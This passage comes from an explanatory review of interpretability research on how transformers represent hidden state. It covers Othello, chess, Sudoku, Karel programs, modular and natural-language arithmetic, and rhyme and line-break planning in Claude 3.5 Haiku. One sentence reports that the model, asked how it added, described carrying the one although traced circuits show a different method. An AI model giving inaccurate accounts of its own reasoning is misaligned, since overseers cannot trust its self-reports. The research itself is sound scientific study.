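If the network uses the represented board, it should give C6 a low probability and give B5, D3 and F5 about the same probability as the other legal moves. No real game can reach the edited position, because every first move flips a disc.

Li and colleagues made edits like this by using gradient descent to adjust the activations, not the parameters, until the probe's output matched the new colour. They repeated this at each later layer. For each test, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 impossible positions.

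Othello-GPT therefore also meets the second standard, because the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. The success with impossible positions also shows that the later layers can handle boards that never occur in the training data. But changing one square at a time does not test whether the representation is consistent across all the move sequences that lead to the same position.

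### Mine and yours

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as empty, held by the player about to move ("mine") or held by the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

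To see why, let m be 1 if the player to move holds a square and −1 if the opponent does. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The square is black exactly when m × t is 1. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product, but a small nonlinear probe can. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were therefore probably doing a small part of the computation, converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the linear probes' accuracy.

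The new labels suit a network that predicts both players' moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for Black and White when it is stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that collected information only from the current player's moves and others that did so only from the opponent's.

The linear representation made editing much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

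The accuracy of more than 99% in this work is for individual squares, although the opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) cites the work as showing that the network encodes the full board with that accuracy. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the real share may be higher. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the end of the game, and that in some positions no layer represented the whole board correctly.

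### Many local rules

A person reading a list of Othello moves would update the board after each one. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for 60 moves, because each update depends on the previous one and would need its own layer. Yet *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board even from a single-layer Othello network, so the network must compute the board without updating it move by move.

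OthelloGPT appears to work out the state of the board partly through a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 analysis that found a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is often right, because a move at the edge may trap the discs next to it. But the move may instead have trapped discs along another line, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The rule covers only these squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs another rule. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that the network adds up many such heuristics, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

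Singh and colleagues looked for rules of this kind automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that ends in a prediction of the neuron's activation. A typical rule is that a neuron is active if one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that belongs to the player whose turn it is, which makes the empty square a legal move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well.

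They also switched off the neurons for one pattern and checked two sets of positions, one where that pattern made a move legal and another where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first set and 0.76% of the second. The neurons contribute to the patterns that their trees describe, but the network usually had another way to find the move. Other researchers have found a mechanism in Othello-GPT that carries changes of ownership forward through the game and doesn't consist of local rules.

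Towards the end of a game, the network may not need the full board to predict legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still worked in late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

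The local rules are consistent with the intervention results. Rules in the earlier layers can compute which player holds each square, and rules in the later layers can use the result to determine the legal moves. The interventions change this intermediate result, and they establish that the later layers depend on it, but not that the network has one general procedure for updating the board. A collection of local rules could produce an accurate board in ordinary games but fail in unusual ones.

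Larger networks have given similar results on ordinary games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all of them proposed an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Partly to avoid relying on probes, Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. This result is further evidence that the board can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't test whether the models use that information.

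Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row, and the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move were as reliable as the first, the rate would be below 0.2%. They conclude that accuracy on single moves can hide weaknesses. The result also casts doubt on whether the models' internal representations of the board are fully coherent, since a model that tracked the position correctly after any legal move should have little trouble with the second one.

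### Chess and the skill of the players

In the early Othello work, editing the board had worked poorly on the network trained on human championship games, perhaps because there were so few of them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead trained networks on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time, in the usual notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on). The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting draws as half. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

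Linear probes classified each square's contents as one of 13 possibilities with 99.6% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 74.7%, which shows that much of a chessboard is easy to guess. The probes were most accurate at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network and layer 6 of 8 in a smaller one.

To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that pawn from the activations. The list of moves still implied that the pawn was there. After the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit, mostly because the unedited network often moved the missing piece. The edits were imprecise. In one example, deleting the pawn on c2 also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

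The next move in a human game depends on the players' skill as well as the position, since a strong player and a beginner often choose differently. Skill is therefore part of the state of the process generating the text, although the text never mentions it. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one.

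He then averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the resulting vector to the network's activations during play. In 5,000 normal games, this raised the network's score against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector reduced the score to 11.9%. The largest improvement came in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the vector raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

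A likely reason is that random moves look like the work of weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, and a good predictor of weak players should predict weak moves. So the network was able to play better than its ordinary output suggested. Both the board and the estimate of skill meet the first two standards, but Karvonen's edits don't test the third.

### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

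A network may divide up the state differently from the way a person would. In Sudoku, the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on texts that each listed a puzzle's clues and then the steps a solving program took, including wrong guesses it later withdrew. The network completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

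Earlier studies of Othello, chess and mazes had found separate features for separate cells, so Kniazev and Fijalkow first used linear probes to look for the digit in each cell of the Sudoku grid. These probes reached at most about 80% accuracy. They then tested whether probes could detect if a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. The probes detected all 243 of these facts (nine digits for each of 27 rows, columns and boxes) perfectly from layer 4 onwards.

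The 243 facts about which digits each row, column and box contains don't directly give the contents of each cell, because a 5 could be in a cell's row, column and box without being in the cell itself. But they do show whether a 5 can go in an empty cell, because it must be missing from all three groups. To find legal placements, a predictor needs to know which cells are empty and which digits each group lacks, but not the exact arrangement of the digits already placed. As with causal states, two grids that differ only in ways that don't affect future moves can share a representation.

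Kniazev and Fijalkow tested on 300 positions whether the network used these facts. They edited the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the row, column and box. At the fourth layer, this changed the top prediction in over 99% of cases, and the new prediction was a valid placement in about 73%. But similar edits at the earliest layers, where the probes had not found this representation, also changed the prediction in at least 95% of cases, so a changed prediction is weak evidence that the network used these facts. The original digit's score did fall further when they edited the middle layers, as expected if the representation mattered most there.

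More specific interventions gave stronger results. Kniazev and Fijalkow found attention heads that lowered the scores of digits already present in particular parts of the grid. For three of these heads, they replaced each head's output with its average, which removed any information specific to the puzzle. The scores of illegal placements then rose in that head's part of the grid and fell slightly elsewhere.

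They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that were active when exactly one digit could still go in a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and 10 had two. In 98.8% of cases, the correct digit already has the highest score for its cell before these neurons act, so they don't determine which digit fits. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount, which keeps the correct digit ahead and makes the cell score higher than others on the grid.

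In 1,000 positions where two cells each had one possible digit left, Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct placement in that cell fell by 0.59 on average, while the score for the other cell rose slightly. Together with the attention-head results, this is good evidence that the network uses its record of rows, columns and boxes, so the study meets the first two standards.

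The study covers only one network and one kind of puzzle. The training text also includes the solving program's steps, so the network never has to solve a whole puzzle in a single forward pass. After each placement, it only has to find one more cell it can fill, or a reasonable guess. As with Christiano's example of written reasoning, the final grid is weaker evidence of internal computation than it would be without those steps.

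### Programs for a grid robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested whether a network learns what programs do from training text that never shows them running. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their programs could use five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

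Each training text gave five starting grids with the grids that resulted, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that produced those results. The text left out the intermediate grids. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 of these programs. Given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked on all of them 92.4% of the time.

They then tried to read the robot's state from the network's activations while it was writing. Probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. At the end of training, average accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the strongest nonlinear one. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

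But the nonlinear probe might have learned to run the programs itself, from a record of the starting grids and instructions. An ordinary control task with random labels can't test this, because random labels don't follow from the instructions in any regular way. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions, recalculated the robot's states, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations contained only a record of the grids and instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones.

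They tried two changes. The first swapped left and right. The second gave most instructions different meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move forward" and "move forward" meant "turn left". The following table shows the effects on a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby.

| Instruction | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | Meanings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | At the start, facing west |
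| Turn right | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| Move forward | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |

The probes were less accurate with the new meanings.

| Probe | Original | Left and right swapped | Meanings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
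| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of the program. The differences are statistically significant, but for the strongest probe the drop from swapping left and right is only 1.7 percentage points. This swap is the fairer comparison because it should leave the task about equally hard for a probe that runs the program itself. But it may understate what the network learned, because a probe can often get the swapped path by mirroring the original. The larger drop for the reassigned meanings is harder to interpret because those programs produce different kinds of paths, with more turning and less movement.

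The control was also useful early in training, when the network at one point wrote the same program for every set of grids, repeating "pick up a marker" nine times. The probes looked accurate then because they had so little to learn. They were about equally accurate with left and right swapped, which showed that their accuracy was not due to anything the network had learned about what programs do.

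Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state after instructions that the network had not yet written. Two instructions ahead, the strongest probe was right 77.3% of the time. Guessing that the robot's state won't change would be right 75.6% of the time, but that requires knowing the present state perfectly. The probe had only imperfect information about the present state, so the activations probably contain some information about what comes next.

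These results meet only the first standard. Jin and Rinard call their control an intervention, but it changes the labels for the probes, not the network's activations. To show that the network uses the robot's state, they would have to change the network's representation of the robot's direction partway through a program and see whether the remaining instructions changed to fit the new direction.

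## Computations found inside networks: arithmetic, planning, and maps of space and time

An intervention can show that a network uses information such as the position on a game board. To find out how the network computes that information, researchers have to trace the steps from one component to the next. They have done this almost completely for a small network that adds numbers, and partly for large models that do arithmetic, write rhyming verse and break text into lines.

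### How to trace a circuit

The simplest tool is ablation. An experimenter switches off part of a network, by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the predictions become. If they become much worse, they depend on that part, but what the part does may still be unclear.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find the components a model uses for arithmetic. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on another, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's output with its saved output from the addition. If this makes the correct answer, 158, less likely and the answer to the addition, 38, more likely, the component carries information that matters to the answer. Repeating the test for every component identifies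 a circuit. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers produced the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons with a much larger set of units, called features, trained to reproduce the neurons' combined output with a penalty for having many features active at once. A feature that is rarely active tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as "the sum ends in 5". The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

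An attribution graph for a single prompt lists the active features and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. The contributions add up exactly because the method fixes the attention weights at their values in the original model. Extra nodes represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained.

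An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently, so researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, so they are evidence that certain mechanisms exist but not of how common those mechanisms are.

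### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers around several circles and adds them by adding angles, as one would on a clock. On a circle with frequency k, the number n is at the angle

360° × k × n / 113.

The network relied on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

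Take 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. The angles add up to 210.3°, which is the position of 37. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it has to combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Here the cosine is (−0.77)(0.34) − (0.64)(0.94) = −0.86, and the sine is (0.64)(0.34) + (−0.77)(0.94) = −0.50. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°.

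The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 if the answer and the sum coincide and lower otherwise. On the circle with k = 14, 45 is only 3.2° away from 37, so one circle isn't enough to separate them clearly. Adding the scores from all five circles does. The table gives the scores if every circle counts equally.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
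|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The waves all peak together only at 37. The next-highest total occurs at both 53 and 21, which are each 16 away from 37.

Nanda and colleagues checked this description against the network's parameters as well as its activations. A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, higher than the 4.73 nats from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

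The network therefore uses the circles, and it correctly computes nearly all the sums it never trained on. Few other studies explain a network's behaviour this completely, but this network has only one layer and performs only one task.

### From memorised answers to a rule

The network took time to learn this method. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,800, for 40,000 passes. It soon got all the training sums right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other sums rose abruptly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

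To follow what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output at many points in training and measured the loss on the training sums. Removing them made little difference while the network relied on memorised answers. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the effect grew as the network gradually switched from memorised answers to rotation, although the loss with the frequencies left in hardly changed. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of the memorised answers.

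Weight decay seems to be why a network replaces a method that already gets every training question right. This common part of training shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to make up for the shrinking. The rotation method gives the same answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. The shift took longer with less weight decay, and it never happened without weight decay or a similar constraint. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes the shift as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The loss doesn't count the bits needed to describe a table or a rule, and weight decay partly makes up for this.

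When the training data included enough of the sums, Nanda and colleagues found no delay, and the loss on new sums fell together with the training loss. Language models are closer to this case, since they rarely train on the same passage thousands of times. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found both the delay and the same trigonometric identities in a network that answers with images instead of tokens.

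### A different algorithm for the same sums

Networks with slightly different designs can learn another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59. Ordinary transformers used rotation, called the Clock algorithm. A version with constant attention weights also put the numbers on circles but used a different method, called the Pizza algorithm.

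The Clock algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling the angle of 3 gives 6, the sum. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction but nearer to the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify the line that contains the midpoint, which is like identifying the slice of a pizza that contains a given point.

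This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then always the centre of the clock, whether the numbers are 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, so Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the algorithms by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were. It did in the network with constant attention, where the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

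Changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel. Both algorithms solve the same problems and arrange numbers in circles, so researchers can't identify the algorithm from good predictions or from a probe that finds circles.

### Two accounts of addition in large models

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, without separate training on sums. Two studies of nearly the same models describe the learned method very differently.

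Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found circles when they studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represented a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

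To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. The real activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the nine numbers that specify a position on the helix raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the activations, also with nine numbers, raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses about a number when it adds. The helix did worse than the standard summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent other things about numbers too.

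In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe the middle layers use trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that step.

Nikankin and colleagues instead describe arithmetic in these models as a "bag of heuristics". They found that about 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers, and looked at which prompts activated each one. In Llama3-8B, one neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of those results. Others responded to an even first number, or to numbers in a certain range. Each heuristic slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the right answer scores highest because more of the heuristics raise its score. Simple patterns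 of this kind fitted 91% of the important neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. Switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the prompt, reduced accuracy almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B. Some neurons failed to respond to prompts that fitted their pattern, and when the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons had usually contributed less to the right answer than when it got a sum right. Pythia's rules developed gradually from the earliest point in training at which it was good at arithmetic, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

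The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers implements a simple rule, and it also detects a number's position on the circle of period 2. But the accounts differ on how regular the network's arithmetic is. A network using a complete set of circles would treat all numbers alike, while one using a bag of rules could have gaps anywhere in the range of numbers it handles.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found an orderly group of neurons that fits parts of both accounts. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. They form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs of each cluster combine into an arrow that points to the sum's position on that cluster's circle, though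 no single neuron computes the sum. Two of the neurons deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

For longer sums, a model also has to keep track of carries from one column to the next. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that a model's activations fall into groups according to the digit it is about to write, and within each group according to the carry. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an explanation for a common mistake in adding ten-digit numbers, where one digit is off by 1. The model's record of the carry is slightly noisy, and the noise sometimes pushes it past the boundary between one digit and the next. A procedure that handled carries exactly, like the one children learn, would not make this mistake.

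### A rough size and a last digit

Anthropic's attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains two paths. One path estimates the sum, with features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 and support a sum near 92. The other path handles the last digit, with features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and support a sum ending in 5. The paths combine at the output to support 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

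Like the circle of period 10, the last-digit path gives the same result for 36 + 59 as for 16 + 29. But it seems to look up 6 + 9 in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and the graph shows no sign of rotation. The approximate path resembles the rules for ranges of numbers that Nikankin and colleagues found. The model therefore has two complementary methods, a general one for the last digit and an approximate one for the size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition, separately from learning to add.

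The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in ordinary text that contained no written sums. In one table of astronomical measurements, each measurement took 38 or 39 minutes. The latest had begun at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next token was the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, and the last digits in this sum are again 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

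This is good evidence for the argument from hard text. The model calculates the year here, although it could have memorised the year of a famous paper, and it uses the same feature for plain sums and tables. The people who wrote the citations probably copied the year without doing any addition, so the model has to do a computation that the writers did not do when they produced the text.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a line of code, `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which the model correctly completed with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing 9, but features that responded to the type of expression made it treat 9 as an intermediate result and multiply it by 3. The model did both steps in a single forward pass. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a related ability in a small transformer that had to look up the values of variables before adding them. The part of the network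 that did the adding worked the same way whether the numbers came from variables or were given directly, and it used the same periodic waves as the modulo-113 network.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to select a rhyme only at the end of the line.

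These features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" feature supported features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, this kind of change had an effect only at the line break token.

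At the line break, a feature for the new line's last word can help prediction even though the next token is only the line's first word. A poet who has a rhyme in mind writes towards it, so a model that has narrowed down the rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. Rofin and colleagues' pre-caching would explain how training can produce such features, since the loss at later tokens also adjusts earlier activations.

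Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the replacement model used to study it may lack the necessary features. Haiku was also trained as an assistant after pretraining, so the experiment can't show that pretraining alone produced the planning.

### Counting characters towards a line break

In many documents, every line has about the same maximum length, so a new line starts when the next word would not fit. To predict the break, a model needs the maximum line length, the length of the current line so far and the length of the next word. The text doesn't contain these numbers, and counting tokens isn't enough because tokens vary in length. If lines can have up to 60 characters and the current one has 54, a space and a four-letter word would fit, but a space and "carefully" would not.

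Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), the study Alexander used as his example. Attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position on one of the curves Alexander described, and each of a series of features is active over one stretch of that curve. Other heads rotate this curve relative to the curve for the full line length, so that the two match when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word is too long to fit.

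When the researchers changed the represented count, the predicted line breaks changed too, which shows that the model uses the count. But the count isn't reliable in every text. Inserting the characters "@@", which have a special meaning in some files that record code changes, could disrupt it by making the counting heads attend to the wrong place.

Here the model tracks a state that no token mentions, and it does so because the state affects where one particular token appears.

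### Maps of space and time

The best-known evidence that language models contain a map of the real world came from probes alone. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the Llama-2 models on news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. Linear probes could then estimate the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and events, for names that weren't in the probes' training data. When plotted, the estimated positions formed a recognisable world map.

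Critics objected that the model may not use the decoded map to make its predictions. Part of the map might also come from the probe. If the activations record only that a town is in France, a probe trained on other French towns can place it in roughly the right spot. Consistent with this, the probes did worse on places in countries missing from their training data.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives a clear example of the difference between decoding a representation from a model and showing that the model uses it. Like many models, Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle, with December next to January. When the model was asked "What month is six months after August?", Feucht and colleagues could decode the circle at the word "August" in many layers. They could not find it at the layer and position where the model combines August with six, which is where the model would need it to answer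 by moving halfway round the circle.

The model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by patching activations from one prompt into another. When they patched the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made it answer February. The model also used the same 28 neurons for weekdays and hours.

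This roundabout method also explains some of the model's errors. The model answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the gap was at most a year, and most of its mistakes came when the count went past December. Patching showed that when the model got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, it had usually computed the right sum, here 30, in its middle layers but failed to turn it into a month. So the model used a coherent representation of numbers, even though its answers about months were unreliable.

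Other experiments show that models use some geographical facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its attribution graph contains an intermediate step for Texas, alongside a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It therefore uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which doesn't require coordinates. The *Polymer* citation is a similar case for time, since the graph included a feature for journals founded around 1960. The model uses particular facts in both cases, but it's still unclear whether it needs anything like the map that the probes recovered.

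### Tracing newer models, code and proofs

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow because someone has to interpret hundreds of features and sort them into groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do this. On 100 prompts about capitals, like the one about Dallas, its groups included the intermediate step in 97 cases. They then used it to label 1,000 graphs for continuations of Wikipedia text, and a second model selected the interesting ones for people to examine. *ADAG* (2026) also groups and describes the parts of a circuit automatically, and it uses the model's own neurons, so there is no need to train a replacement.

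Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. The original graphs show what information attention moves from one token to another but not why attention connects those tokens, which is one of the method's main gaps. A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds this part of the computation, which allowed Anthropic's researchers to confirm some explanations they had been unable to test before.

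Progress has been slower on the kinds of text that matter most to the argument. *CodeCircuit* (2026) explores whether attribution graphs can help judge whether model-written code is correct, a different task from tracing how a model follows a program as it runs. The clearest traced example for code is still the short expression that gives 27. None of these studies traces a prediction like the missing symbol in Hartshorne's proof, where the model would have to combine geometry with a page of earlier text. The large models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, well before models began to prove major theorems. Williamson told mathematicians in 2026 that the field is still far from understanding what happens inside a large transformer.

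## Accurate prediction without a coherent internal model

A coherent internal model is consistent across all the histories that lead to the same state, and it carries over to new tasks. Most of the experiments with probes and interventions tested for neither property. A low loss doesn't guarantee them, because a network can be wrong about many states and still predict almost every token well.

### How little a rare mistake costs

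The loss is an average over tokens, so each distinction between states counts in proportion to how often it matters. Suppose a model confuses two states that it needs to tell apart only once in 10,000 tokens, and that the confusion costs 1 bit each time. Its average loss then rises by

1/10,000 × 1 bit = 0.0001 bits per token.

If confusing two states adds 0.0001 bits per token to a model's loss, a perplexity of 13 rises by less than 0.001. A model could confuse a hundred such pairs and its loss would rise by only 0.01 bits per token, yet it would be unreliable in exactly those cases.

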